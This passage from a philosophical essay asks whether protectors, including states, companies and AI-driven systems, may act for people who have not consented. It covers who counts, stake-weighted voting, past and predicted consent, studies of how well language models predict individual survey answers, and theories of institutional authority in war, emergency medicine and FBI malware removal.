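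A protector who builds up a defence in small steps faces the same difficulty. If each step slightly endangers people who refused and slightly helps people who accepted, she might reject every step on its own even though the whole programme would save lives. Or she might approve the whole programme without noticing that its last few steps add danger for almost no benefit. She needs to compare the complete versions of the programme she could carry out and ask what share of people would have to accept each one.

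## Whose agreement counts, and how can it be established?

A rule that 36% of people must accept a protective action cannot be applied until the protector knows who counts and what they have said. The calculations so far assumed that both were known. In practice, people disagree about who should be counted, and most of those counted have usually not said whether they accept the action.

### A vote cannot decide who may vote

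Parry imagines a majority vote on whether to cap the salaries of British professional footballers. If only fans of the richest clubs vote, they reject the cap, since it would hurt their teams most. If fans of every club vote, it passes. If all British citizens vote, it fails again because, Parry supposes, most of them want the best players to come to Britain. A vote on which electorate to use would not help, since that vote would need an electorate too. Political theorists call the problem of deciding who should vote the demos problem, or the boundary problem.

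The obvious electorate for an armed intervention, everyone who belongs to the state concerned, includes the people committing the abuses. With this electorate, France could have intervened against the Assad regime's abuses in Syria only if most Syrians were in favour. Where a majority persecutes a minority, the majority could forbid the rescue by voting against it.

In *Revolution and Intervention*, Renzo gives two reasons for excluding wrongdoers from the decision. First, people who persecute their fellow citizens show that they don't value making decisions with them, which makes them unfit to take part in this one. Second, nobody may pursue a goal by wrongfully harming others, alone or through a group, so wrongdoers have no complaint when someone stops them. Renzo also excludes people who share responsibility indirectly, such as those who could have protested without unreasonable sacrifice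 but kept quiet because the regime protected their income. Innocent members keep their say, because otherwise wrongdoers could take away everyone else's right to decide by behaving badly.

The argument is convincing about the man sawing at the elevator cable, but its wider version would be dangerous if a protector applied it. Renzo also gives no weight to opposition that rests on trivial reasons or a negligent lack of thought. A protector allowed to discount opponents for complicity or poor reasons could turn almost any majority into a minority. It seems safer to exclude only the people whose wrongdoing the action would stop.

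Another option is to ask only the victims. Parry supposes that paramilitaries start attacking civilians in Northern Ireland, that the British government cannot restore order, and that France offers to help. If every UK citizen had a say, the English majority could block the rescue even if all the civilians under attack wanted it. It is hard to see why uninvolved people in London or Newcastle should have that power.

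The example works because the French operation would hardly affect anyone in England. Most wars have wider effects. They can kill bystanders, ruin them, drive them from their homes or change the institutions they live under. If these effects give a person a claim to be heard, citizenship seems irrelevant, because a family just across the border may be in as much danger as one just inside it. This leads to the view that everyone the action would significantly affect should have a say. The people who pay for it may also have a claim, since citizens normally have a say in how their state spends their money, but that claim is weaker if they have a duty to help. Parry's example is the American Lend-Lease programme of the Second World War, which may have been justified whether or not US taxpayers endorsed it.

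Software can affect a similar range of people. Suppose a messaging company plans to block all messages from one telephone network because fraudsters use it. The fraudsters' objections don't count. The customers who receive the messages are the beneficiaries, the network's honest users are bystanders, and the company's subscribers pay for the block.

These groups do not have to take part in a single vote. On the accounts that Parry and Bowen defend, a person's answer affects only how her own benefit and danger are counted. The network's honest users can therefore object to losing their service without being able to veto the customers' protection. The boundary problem arises mainly with votes. It returns when an action also reshapes shared institutions, because that decision belongs to a group, and someone has to say which group.

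### Should people with more at stake count for more?

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the choice would affect their interests. They define interests as how well a person's life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake. The proposal also addresses the boundary problem of who should have a say, because it gives power to everyone with a stake and no one else.

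Suppose a town of 100 adults votes on whether to build a floodgate. Without it, 40 of them will lose their homes, which we can count as ten units each. With it, the other 60 will lose a pleasant view, which we can count as one unit each. The town rejects the floodgate by 60 to 40 if all votes count equally, but approves it by 400 to 60 if votes are weighted by stake.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result of this kind. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. When the choice is between *x* and *y*, that person's vote has the weight

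|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the total weight behind *x* equals what its supporters would gain from it, and the total weight behind *y* equals what its supporters would lose if *x* won. So *x* wins exactly when people would gain more from it in total than they would lose, after the adjustment for the badly off.

This resembles the cost-benefit analysis that could replace consent in Grill's discussion. If a protector already knows what everyone has at stake, it is unclear why she should ask them anything. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a person's stakes show how much a decision matters to them, but not which option they favour. A planner may know that a new road will transform a village without knowing whether the villagers want it.

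But their rule gives the wrong answer in the elevator case. Each of the four pacifists will die unless the passer-by shoots, so each has as much at stake as the fifth passenger, and the pacifists win the vote four to one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people vote for what serves their interests, and the pacifists are voting against their own survival. A protector who wants to weight answers should therefore weight refusals by how much the people refusing would lose if the protector acted, as in the formula for dangerous protection.

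In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighted voting with a case of three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses the decision they care about most. If votes are weighted by how much each proposal matters to the voter, all three pass.

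Weighting votes by stakes could give the rich more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not be a large interest, and that a poor community's stake in its traditional land may outweigh a billionaire's investment. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, quoted in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, objects to unequal votes in principle, holding that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". The article argues that people with different stakes can have unequal votes and still relate as equals. Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking voters to weigh other people's stakes before they vote. For a protective action, this avoids the need for official weights, which would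 often let a protector who set them determine the result.

Some people with a large stake in a decision cannot say whether they agree. McMahan and Frowe used the example of young children to show that no real population refuses unanimously. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the children's share of power to trustees, not necessarily the parents, who are likely to judge the children's interests well. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the whole electorate can represent children on major political questions, because parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. In an emergency that threatens one child, though, the parents are usually the natural people to ask.

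### Getting an answer and trusting it

Parry identifies communication as one difficulty in finding out what people want. Crises can move too fast for anyone to ask, and oppressive governments stop people from saying what they think. A rule that always required an explicit yes would let such a government protect itself from intervention by silencing its victims. *Revolution and Intervention* adds that a community may be unable to answer because it cannot get word out or because the regime has stopped it from deciding at all. An outsider has to estimate the community's decision in the first case, but in the second there is no decision to estimate.

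The other difficulty is validity, since people may answer clearly but from false beliefs or fear. They may refuse help because a regime has frightened them, or ask for it because a rebel group has. Persuasion by the protector can raise similar doubts, including when the protector is a persuasive AI system. Even without pressure, people may struggle to understand a proposal when nobody can predict how it will unfold, as is usually true of a war.

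Oppressive ideology is the hardest case. Parry imagines that most North Koreans refuse rescue because they believe the Kim dynasty has a divine right to rule them. Their refusal doesn't seem to make intervention wrong, but it is disrespectful for outsiders to declare a whole population incompetent to judge its own situation. Where the belief came from and what sustains it may matter. If the people who commit the abuses produced the belief and censor every challenge to it, respecting the refusal means letting the abusers answer on their victims' behalf. A pacifist who has heard the arguments against pacifism and rejected them is in a different position, even if her parents taught her the doctrine.

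Protectors also have reasons to claim consent that nobody gave. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) note that members of the US policy elite regularly claim that local populations welcome American intervention. They asked 3,360 US citizens to judge ten hypothetical interventions each, and conclude that Americans take a moral position on intervention rather than looking only at costs and the chance of success. If a claim of local consent can win support at home, a government has a motive to make it on weak evidence.

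### Past and hypothetical consent

When nobody can consent or refuse now, an earlier decision may be enough. Parry gives the example of an unconscious patient with a tattoo refusing blood transfusions. Renzo applies the idea to political communities, which can sign treaties specifying who may intervene, when and how. If a country has agreed in advance to no-fly zones but rejected air raids, an intervener who can choose between the two should not bomb it.

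Renzo's historical example is the 1960 treaty in which Cyprus authorised Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to intervene to restore the order it set up. Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, uses the same treaty to show why past consent fits groups less well than individuals. The leaders who signed it may not have spoken for all Cypriots then, let alone for Cypriots now. It is also unclear whether Greek and Turkish Cypriots form one group or two, which affects whose wishes an intervention would respect. Weltman cites Thomas Jefferson's complaint that two-thirds of the adults alive when Virginia adopted its constitution were dead 40 years later. Renzo answers that we think old treaties and constitutions still bind the people who live under them.

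The objection is weaker if a protector records each person's answer rather than one answer for the group. It can then count the consent a resident gave last year while treating new residents as not having answered. But few people leave instructions of this kind. In medicine, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people never write an advance directive, and that the directives people do write often fail to cover the situation that arises.

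If there is no earlier answer, Renzo would ask what the community would say if it could, judging by its actual values rather than by what ideally rational people would say. Similarly, a doctor who knows that an unconscious patient is devout and fiercely independent should be guided by those facts rather than by her own view of what is best for him. Renzo treats hypothetical consent only as the best available evidence that an action is compatible with the values of the people it affects. He doesn't claim that it changes what others may do in the way that real consent does.

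Renzo suggests that such evidence could come from the surveys that the International Committee of the Red Cross carried out in 12 war-torn countries, which included questions about intervention. Weltman doubts that outsiders will read the evidence well, noting that the American government misjudged how Iraqis would receive an invasion. Both can be right, because a survey from before the crisis is better than an intervener's guess, but people who favoured intervention in general may still oppose the one that takes place.

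### Asking some people on behalf of others

Another substitute is to ask people who resemble those at risk. Parry mentions a representative sample of the population, members of its diaspora, and people elsewhere who have lived through a similar intervention. Members of the diaspora can speak more freely, but many left because they disagreed with those who stayed, and they will not be in physical danger if the intervention goes badly.

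Han's *Exploring a Role of Mini-Public in the Just War Theories* recommends deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people discuss a question in depth before giving their views. Jordy Rocheleau, whose book Han is discussing, replies that interveners could rarely collect good data in an authoritarian state at war, and that nobody should trust a poll run by the side that wants to invade. Participants would also need to judge the means and likely effects of the particular plan, which is much harder than accepting or rejecting the idea of help.

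A sample provides an estimate of how many people in the whole population would accept protection, but it does not give consent for anyone outside it. When protection is indivisible, a protector cannot treat those who accept differently from the rest, so an estimate of the share who accept may be nearly all she needs. A random sample of 1,000 people would estimate a share near 36% to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

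Samples are much less useful for very low thresholds. Parry's rule required only 0.01% acceptance, or 100 people, when rescuing a million people would kill 20 bystanders. A sample of 1,000 would probably include none of those 100. Even if everyone in the sample refused, as many as 3,000 people in the population might still be willing. A protector who relies on a tiny willing minority therefore has to find its members and hear from them directly.

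### What silence shows

Parry suggests using the opt-out standard when explicit, past and hypothetical consent are all unavailable. Suppose a protector asks everyone at risk, and 10% accept, 5% refuse and 85% say nothing. Under an opt-in rule, 10% count as in favour, but under an opt-out rule 95% do, so the choice of rule matters far more than the threshold.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what people want. Two-thirds of those who replied said yes, but people who reply may differ from people who don't. If a protector needs 36% of the population to accept, she already has 10%, so she needs about 31% of those who didn't reply to be willing. She could find out whether they are by contacting a random sample of them by telephone or in person. This would cost much less than asking everybody again, and she would also learn whether they had ever received the question.

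Silence can also mean that a person has little at stake. In the floodgate vote, if 21 of the 60 people who care about the view don't vote, the floodgate passes by 40 to 39 even though each vote counts equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention this effect of abstention, but they warn that people also fail to vote when they have important interests at stake.

The ideas of Parry and Bowen suggest a way to count silent people besides opt-in and opt-out, though neither philosopher proposes it. Because a silent person has neither refused the benefit nor accepted the danger, the benefit still counts in favour of the action and her right not to be endangered still counts against it. Suppose the action would save each person from certain death, and the danger it poses to each is given five times its normal weight. If the danger is a 10% chance of death, a silent person adds 1 − (5 × 0.1), or half a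 life, to the case for acting. If it is 30%, she adds half a life to the case against. The benefit and the weighted danger are equal at 20%. This fits Parry's suggestion that riskier interventions need a more demanding standard of consent.

Terms of service require users to click rather than stay silent, but the click cannot distinguish willing users from unwilling ones, because everyone must click to get an account. Suppose an AI company's terms allow it to "take measures to protect users", and every user has accepted them. The company can then report 100% acceptance, and the figure would be the same even if half its users disliked the idea but wanted an account more.

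The click is also weak evidence that a person understood what she accepted, particularly if the wording is vague and the document is long. It is no evidence of agreement from people who never opened an account but might be harmed by the measure. A click may be enough for routine steps that any user would expect, such as filtering spam. For anything more serious, the company would need to ask separately, describe the measure in plain words, and let people refuse without losing the service. Agreement given this way could later count as past consent.

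### Acting first in order to ask

Parry describes a proposal by Allen Buchanan that would sometimes allow outside intervention without consent, so that the population can then give or refuse it. An outside force might impose a ceasefire, separate the two sides, and then find out what people want once they can speak freely. Anything further would require their explicit and valid consent, and neither proxies nor hypothetical answers could replace it.

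Parry worries that by the time interveners have done enough to let people speak freely, they may already have achieved most of their aims, so asking for consent would come too late to matter. This is more troubling given Buchanan's view, as Renzo (2018) describes it, that there are often reasons to disregard the consent of an oppressed population and intervene before a revolution starts. Renzo replies that political self-determination limits intervention more tightly than Buchanan thinks.

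Acting before getting someone's agreement is easier to justify when the first step does little harm and is easy to reverse. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour while it contacts the customer. The hold protects her in the meantime, and if she says the payment is genuine, she has lost only a little time. If the first step is dangerous or permanent, as a military ceasefire operation may be, calling it preliminary does not make it easier to justify.

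### How well can language models predict people's answers?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence that language models can simulate survey responses accurately, at least for individuals. If the simulations were accurate, a protector might not need to ask anybody, since a model can produce a million responses faster than a polling company can collect a thousand real ones.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, from a small open one to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had each model predict a real person's survey answers from characteristics such as age, sex and education, using ten questions from a survey of Americans or 16 from a survey covering 63 countries. They compared the predictions with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the American questions, the best models only matched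 the table's accuracy. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The larger models in this test did not fix the problem, though newer systems may do better.

Other studies report similar limits:

- In *SocioBench* (2025), models generally predicted individuals' survey answers correctly 30–40% of the time.
- *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found exact accuracy of about 28–41% for three models. Accuracy on a two-way version of the answers was higher, at 63–73% for questions about gender and politics, but only 52–59% for religion.
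- *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) tested models on abortion and immigration across 395 narrowly defined groups. The larger models mostly scored between 50% and 60%, and they predicted some groups much worse.

The religion result matters for consent because religious belief is a common reason for refusing protection. A yes-or-no prediction that is right 52% of the time is barely better than chance.

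*SocioBench* also reports lower accuracy for African respondents than for people in Europe, North America and Oceania. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate how far identity determines opinion. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. A model with this fault would be too confident that a member of a pacifist church refuses armed protection and that her neighbour outside the church accepts it.

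Good overall accuracy can hide errors about particular groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real demographic groups in 164 test combinations. The median score was 0.832 for closeness to the groups' real answers but only 0.060 for recovering the differences between groups. Giving every group the same average answer matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164. If a small minority mostly refuses a measure that everyone else accepts, a model could therefore score well while missing the refusals.

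*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that researchers can calibrate models to give unbiased estimates of a whole population's answers, even though individual answers remain hard to predict. Calibration requires some real answers, and without it the estimate can be far off. Suppose only 20% of a population would accept an action, and a model predicts each person's answer correctly 70% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. The model will predict that 38% would accept, made up of 14% who would and 24% who would not. That passes a 36% threshold, although the true figure is well below it. If the protector asks enough real people to learn the model's error rate, she can correct the estimate to 20%. She still needs a survey, but the model makes it cheaper.

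### Can a prediction stand in for consent?

Medical ethics has the most developed debate about whose agreement counts. When a patient can no longer decide, relatives or other surrogates often try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes surrogates as often inaccurate, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance. According to research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew*, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand may not help much.

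Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want, based on characteristics such as age, education and religion. A newer proposal would instead train a language model on the patient's own digital records.

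Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). If the records show what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives can read them directly, with more context than the model preserves. If they don't, the model can only use what similar people want, while making the result sound personal. The argument is strong for one patient whose family has time to read the records, but weaker for a million people in an emergency, because nobody could read all their records and a model might find relevant statements they had made. Even then, the protector should rely on those statements, not on guesses about what they leave out.

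There is little direct evidence about treatment choices. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test in which language models used descriptions of patients' values to make recommendations for 50 simulated patients who could not decide for themselves. Such a test can show whether a model applies stated values sensibly, but not whether its recommendations would match the choices of a real person who had left no statement.

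Even a more accurate model could predict only what a patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates that question from the moral claim that others ought to act on the decision. Consent is an act by which a person releases others from duties they would otherwise have. A correct forecast that a neighbour would lend her car does not give anyone permission to take it. People also change their minds. The article on medical futility cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably, and it concludes that predictions should inform a decision but not determine it alone.

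Like hypothetical consent, predicted consent is most defensible when the people at risk can't answer and have left no instructions. It is hard to defend when they can answer, and a company that can run a model over a million user records can usually message those users and ask them.

Predicted refusals should be trusted more than predicted acceptances, because acting on a wrong one often does less harm. If a model predicts that a community will object to a measure, the protector can ask that community first, and if the model is wrong she loses only a little time. If she treats a predicted acceptance as permission, the people who would have refused may not find out until after she has acted. This asymmetry disappears in an emergency with no time to ask, because a protector who acts on a wrongly predicted refusal could leave people to die who wanted to live.

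## Can an institution authorise protection for people who did not agree?

A protector who cannot ask everyone, or who has asked and found that many refuse, may turn to a parliament, court or agency that claims to decide for the whole group. If someone has refused a dangerous rescue, an institution could let the benefit to that person count in favour of the rescue again, lift that person's right not to be endangered, or give the protector another reason to act. Theories of authority in war differ over which of these an institution can do.

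### What authorisation adds to the case for acting

Lazar counts a lack of authorisation against a war's proportionality. He also argues that authorisation strengthens the case for fighting, because it lets the reasons of a community's members pass to the people who fight for them.

A mother has a stronger reason to protect her daughter than a stranger does, and if she asks a neighbour to help, he can act on her reason as well as his own. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* applies this to armies. People have duties to protect those they love from the severe harms of war, and soldiers who fight for a community can act on the reasons that apply to its members.

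Authorisation could change whether a war is proportionate, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a war would do 100 units of good and 95 of harm, and fighting without authorisation counts as another ten units of harm. The war is then proportionate for an army that the community has authorised, but disproportionate for a militia that it has not. Now suppose another war would do 90 units of good and 95 of harm, so an outsider may not fight it. The community's own soldiers may fight it if the members' special reasons to protect one another count for ten more units in its favour, and authorisation passes those reasons to the soldiers.

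Lazar concludes that if democracies are better at gaining their communities' authorisation, some wars are proportionate only if a democracy fights them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war similarly concludes that democratic states have somewhat wider rights to fight than other states and non-state movements. The advantage is a matter of degree. If the harm in the first example were 80, even the militia could fight, and if it were 120, no vote in the example would be enough.

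This account does not cover the members who voted no. Someone who authorises an army can plausibly lend it her reasons, but a pacifist who opposes the war has lent it none. Lazar can accept this gap because he denies that victims have a general veto over their own defence. But for anyone who accepts Parry's power of prudential exclusion, the vote would have to make a benefit count again after the pacifist has ruled it out, and the transfer of reasons does not explain how it could.

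### Whose permission is needed

Benbaji separates four groups that people tend to run together when they say that a country goes to war:

- Actor is the government that decides on the war and the army that fights it.
- Political Society is the larger group in whose name they fight.
- Beneficiary is the group whose good the war is meant to secure.
- Bearer is the group that supplies the resources and faces the war's internal risks.

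In a war of national defence, the people in whose name the war is fought, the people on whose behalf it is fought and the people who bear the risk are usually the same. In a humanitarian intervention, they can be different. Some politicians described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as fought in the name of the American people but on behalf of the Iraqis, who also bore much of the risk.

Benbaji gives Political Society, Beneficiary and Bearer each a veto. He illustrates Beneficiary's veto with Finland's war against the Soviet Union. As he describes it, defeat was obvious from the start, and the war's only purpose was to avoid surrendering without a fight. The government was therefore justified in making the Finns fight only if that symbolic good mattered enough to them. Bearer's veto may explain why President Clinton would intervene in Kosovo from the air but not with ground troops. If the people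 supplying the soldiers will not accept casualties, they can limit the intervention to methods that protect those soldiers.

The veto also applies to people who ought to be acting in a group's name but are not. Hezbollah does not fight Israel in the name of the Lebanese people, but many people think it should fight in Lebanon's name or not at all, because it uses Lebanon's territory and sovereignty. On Benbaji's reading, its war could be just only if the Lebanese authorised it, however good its cause. A protector that uses something belonging to everyone therefore still needs authorisation, even if it claims to act only for itself.

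*Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* accepts the distinction between the groups but rejects the idea that each has authority over the war. When the United States defended South Korea, each government had authority over its own people. South Korea's consent removed the objection that states should not interfere in one another's affairs, but it did not give South Korea authority over the United States.

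This correction matters when a protector has valid authorisation, but not from the people it would put at risk. The US Congress can decide whether Americans must pay for a rescue abroad, but it cannot accept the danger on behalf of the foreigners being rescued. Similarly, a company's shareholders can approve the cost of a protective measure, but their approval does not amount to anyone's consent to be put at risk by it.

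### The objection that authority adds nothing

In the 1970s the philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote that declarations of war, uniforms and solemn speeches "in no way reduce the burden of justification for an act of killing". Philosophers called reductivists, including McMahan, Fabre and Frowe, have developed this thought into a theory. *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (Parry, 2017) divides the theory into two claims. The continuity thesis holds that the same moral principles govern war and private violence. The content thesis holds that killing people who have not consented to it can be justified only if they are liable to defensive harm or if killing them prevents a much greater evil.

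Together these claims challenge the idea that an institution's permission can help justify a war. If liability and lesser evil are enough to justify a war, nobody needs an institution's permission to fight it. If they are also necessary, permission cannot make up for their absence, so a killing that would be wrong for a private citizen is just as wrong for a soldier with orders from an elected government.

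Two cases support the claim that permission is unnecessary. Benbaji describes a general who sees that a neighbouring state is about to attack. His political leaders do not believe it, and waiting for their order would waste thousands of lives on both sides, so he strikes first without it. Fabre imagines Roosevelt taking the United States into the Second World War without the approval of Congress or the public. It seems unreasonable to call either war unjust only because it lacked permission. The general and the president may have done something wrong, but the wrong seems small compared with the harm they prevented.

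The most important claim for people who did not agree is that permission is insufficient. If that is right, a parliament's vote to authorise the grenade in Elevator 3 does not change the moral position of the bystander beside the shaft or of the four passengers who asked the passer-by not to throw it.

One reply is that reductivists have described individual defence too narrowly. Parry thinks that even a passer-by needs a victim's consent before defending them. If so, liability and lesser evil were never enough to justify defence, and having authority over a war could simply mean having the consent of the people for whom it is fought. This keeps the requirement of authority without giving institutions any special power. But authority would still depend on individual consent, so this reply does not explain how an institution could authorise protection for people who refused. That would require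 authority that does not come from each person's consent.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz proposed that one person has authority over another when the other would act better by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. Suppose two siblings cannot agree on how to divide their late mother's estate because each is biased. If an arbitrator is more impartial than they are, they will do better to follow the arbitrator's ruling. They must also stop arguing the merits. The ruling already reflects the considerations on each side, so a sibling who weighed it against those considerations would count them twice. If the siblings reopened the question, they would also lose the benefit of having an arbitrator. Raz therefore says that an authoritative directive pre-empts, or replaces, the reasons it was based on.

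Benbaji uses this account to defend the vetoes of Beneficiary and Bearer. He assumes that political leaders are tempted by fame, legacy and power, and run little personal risk in a war. He also assumes that the people meant to benefit know better than their leaders how much the promised good is worth to them, and that those who must bear a war's burdens will prefer any decent peaceful alternative. If these assumptions hold, leaders will start fewer unjust wars if they obey a veto than if they trust their own judgement. Beneficiaries are sensitive to the good a war might do, and bearers to much of the burden it imposes, so together they track two of the main factors in proportionality.

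Benbaji's argument resembles the view that refusals are evidence, but it gives refusals more force. A leader who treats a veto as evidence adds it to her other reasons and may still decide to fight. On Benbaji's account, she should stop weighing those reasons, because the veto is meant to correct her weighing. He makes exceptions where the groups are radically uninformed or clearly mistaken. These exceptions are sensible, but a biased leader will be quick to conclude that they apply.

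This argument also supports only a power to block a war. Benbaji says that a veto makes it wrong for those subject to it to fight a just war, but does not make the war unjust. The argument does not show that approval by the relevant groups would make a war permissible.

Parry argues that an institution can sometimes make it permissible for its agents to cause harm that liability and lesser evil would not justify. In some areas, such as war, acting well can involve seriously harming people. People differ in how well they judge when to cause such harm and how well they can coordinate, so some will act better overall by obeying an institution than by deciding each case alone. An institution can be worth obeying even if it makes mistakes, so some of its mistaken orders will still bind the people who receive them.

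Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint must decide which vehicles to stop by force. On her own, she would make 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions. If she followed orders from a headquarters with better intelligence, she would make five. She could not identify those five without repeating headquarters' analysis, and if she tried, her mistakes would soon rise back to 20. On Parry's view, she should obey, and she acts permissibly even when she follows a mistaken order to stop a driver who was not liable to any harm.

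She has no duty to follow an order if she can see that it is wrong without redoing the analysis, for example because it makes no sense on any plausible reading of the facts, or if she has good evidence that headquarters is lying or incompetent. The kind of mistake also matters. If her 20 errors would delay innocent drivers and headquarters' five errors would kill them, the lower error rate is a poor reason to obey.

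Parry thinks only the service argument for authority might give soldiers a duty to obey that withstands the duty not to kill, because it rests on doing better at distributing harm itself. If soldiers had to obey only because they had promised to, or out of gratitude, fair play or respect for a democratic decision, he thinks the duty not to kill would obviously take priority. He adds that the service argument's conditions are demanding and that many states, including generally legitimate ones, will fail to meet them across the whole field of war.

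Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the relation between headquarters and the soldier. The driver is not part of that relation and gets no service from it. He can still complain to headquarters, which cannot plausibly defend itself by saying that it followed orders. An institution's mistake may excuse, and perhaps even justify, what its agents did without justifying the orders it gave them.

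The service argument applies better to people who disagree with their protector when they are the ones subject to authority. If a flood agency predicts water levels much better than residents can, a resident who thinks the river will not rise may have a duty to follow an evacuation order, because the agency is the better judge of the fact in dispute. The same reasoning does not apply to the pacifists in the elevator, who have not misjudged the rifle or the fall, or to the people under Bowen's tyranny who care more about stability than about political freedom. An agency can know more than they do about what will happen without being a better judge of what is worth risking their lives for.

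### What the losers of a vote owe the winners

Disagreements about values need a different argument, and Benbaji offers one that applies to the group in whose name a war is fought. In the example, two parties, Greens and Capitalists, disagree about how to spend a sum of money for the benefit of future generations. If they cannot decide, the money disappears and both score zero. If either party gets its way, it gains ten by its own measure and the other loses two. A fair procedure that gives each an even chance of winning has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 for each party, which is better than deadlock. Each party therefore has reason to accept the procedure in advance. Because they accepted a fair procedure, the loser has a duty to respect the result, even if it knows the result is unjust.

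This is the most promising account of how a decision could bind people who voted against it, but it fails when a party is too unlikely to win or has too much to lose. With the same stakes, a party with a probability *p* of winning can expect 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above one in six. A permanent minority that wins one vote in ten can expect to lose 0.8 each time and would do better with no procedure. If the loser lost 12 instead of two, even a fair coin would leave both parties worse off on average than deadlock.

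So the argument works for groups whose members take turns winning and can each bear to lose, but not for a small religious community that a majority outvotes every time, or for anyone who would die if they lost. Parry reached a similar limit by different reasoning, rejecting majority rule for basic interests and leaving it open for less basic ones.

The procedural argument also explains what was wrong with the general's attack. His fellow citizens had an accepted procedure for settling disagreements about when to fight, and by deceiving the politicians he excluded them all from it. Benbaji says this makes the decision morally defective without making the war unjust. He thinks the duty to respect the procedure pre-empts most reasons to violate it, because a promise to accept the result is pointless if each party keeps it only when it agrees with the result. That seems right for most decisions,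 but it is hard to believe when obedience would lead to thousands of deaths.

### A state's authority without anyone's authorisation

*Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* takes a more radical position, derived from Kant. It holds that a state may decide for its people because it competently administers justice among them, not because they authorised it. When private people who stand as equals disagree about a joint decision, none of them may impose an answer on the rest, so they cannot settle it without unanimous consent. A legitimate state exists to end that kind of deadlock, and it may do so without each citizen's agreement.

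The paper limits this authority by distinguishing private from public war. A war is private if people defend their private rights with their own means, and they need no authority for that. It is public if it defends something the people hold together, such as self-government, or relies on public means such as taxes and conscription. Anyone who fights a public war without legitimate authority dominates the people they claim to be helping, because they make a decision that belongs to everyone and use everyone's resources to carry it out. The requirement for legitimate authority can be overridden in extreme conditions if the case for fighting is strong enough.

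If this is right, an institution can authorise a good deal for people who did not agree. It can tax them for a flood barrier, close a road they wanted open, and decide which agency answers an attack. But the argument only covers matters that are already public. The paper treats people's lives and limbs as private rights, and a parliament that may raise taxes for hospitals does not thereby gain the authority to decide whether a particular patient accepts a transfusion. Indivisible protective actions are difficult because they use public means but some of their effects fall on private rights. A state may be entitled to open a floodgate, for example, and each farmer downstream may still have a legitimate complaint about what the water does to him.

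### When nobody can ask in time

Existing institutions already authorise protective or potentially protective actions for people who have not agreed, and they seldom decide by counting how many people consent. Emergency medicine has one of the most explicit schemes. A patient with a severe head injury or a stopped heart cannot consent to join a trial of a new treatment, and relatives may not arrive in time. A 1996 US Food and Drug Administration regulation lets researchers enrol such patients without consent, but only if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research offers the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit, with risks that are reasonable in the circumstances.

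An ethics board makes the decision, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in the study. The researchers must first consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and publicly announce its plans, risks and expected benefits. The board may change or reject a study in response to the consultation, but no minimum share of the community has to approve.

There are still ways to refuse. The researchers must try to reach a legal representative while the treatment could still work or, failing that, a family member who can object. They must also tell patients who recover, or their representatives, about the trial and let them leave it. Some trials have also given out bracelets that residents can wear to decline in advance, which lets one person opt out without excluding anyone else. But this puts the burden on residents to hear about a trial they will probably never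 be in and to wear a bracelet every day to avoid it.

RAMPART, a trial approved under this scheme, found that paramedics could treat prolonged seizures with an injection into a muscle at least as effectively as with the slower intravenous method. A trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme, approved in the same way, drew heavy criticism because patients could keep receiving the substitute after they reached hospitals that had real blood. If the critics were right, then, as the reductivist objection would predict, the consultations and the board's approval did not make that part of the study permissible. A board that applies the regulation properly should reach the same verdict, because the regulation requires it to judge the risks and benefits as well as confirm that the researchers followed the steps.

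Removing malicious software from other people's computers raises a similar problem, because the owners often do not know the software is there. In 2021 attackers broke into many organisations' email servers through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the shells after public warnings, but others did not. A federal court in Texas then authorised the FBI to enter hundreds of servers in the United States, copy the shells as evidence and delete them. The agents did not repair the flaws or search for other malware.

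The Justice Department announced a larger operation in January 2025. French investigators had found a way to command a spying program called PlugX to delete itself, and the FBI obtained warrants to send the command to thousands of infected computers in the United States. According to the department, agents had first tested the command to check that it would not affect the machines' legitimate functions.

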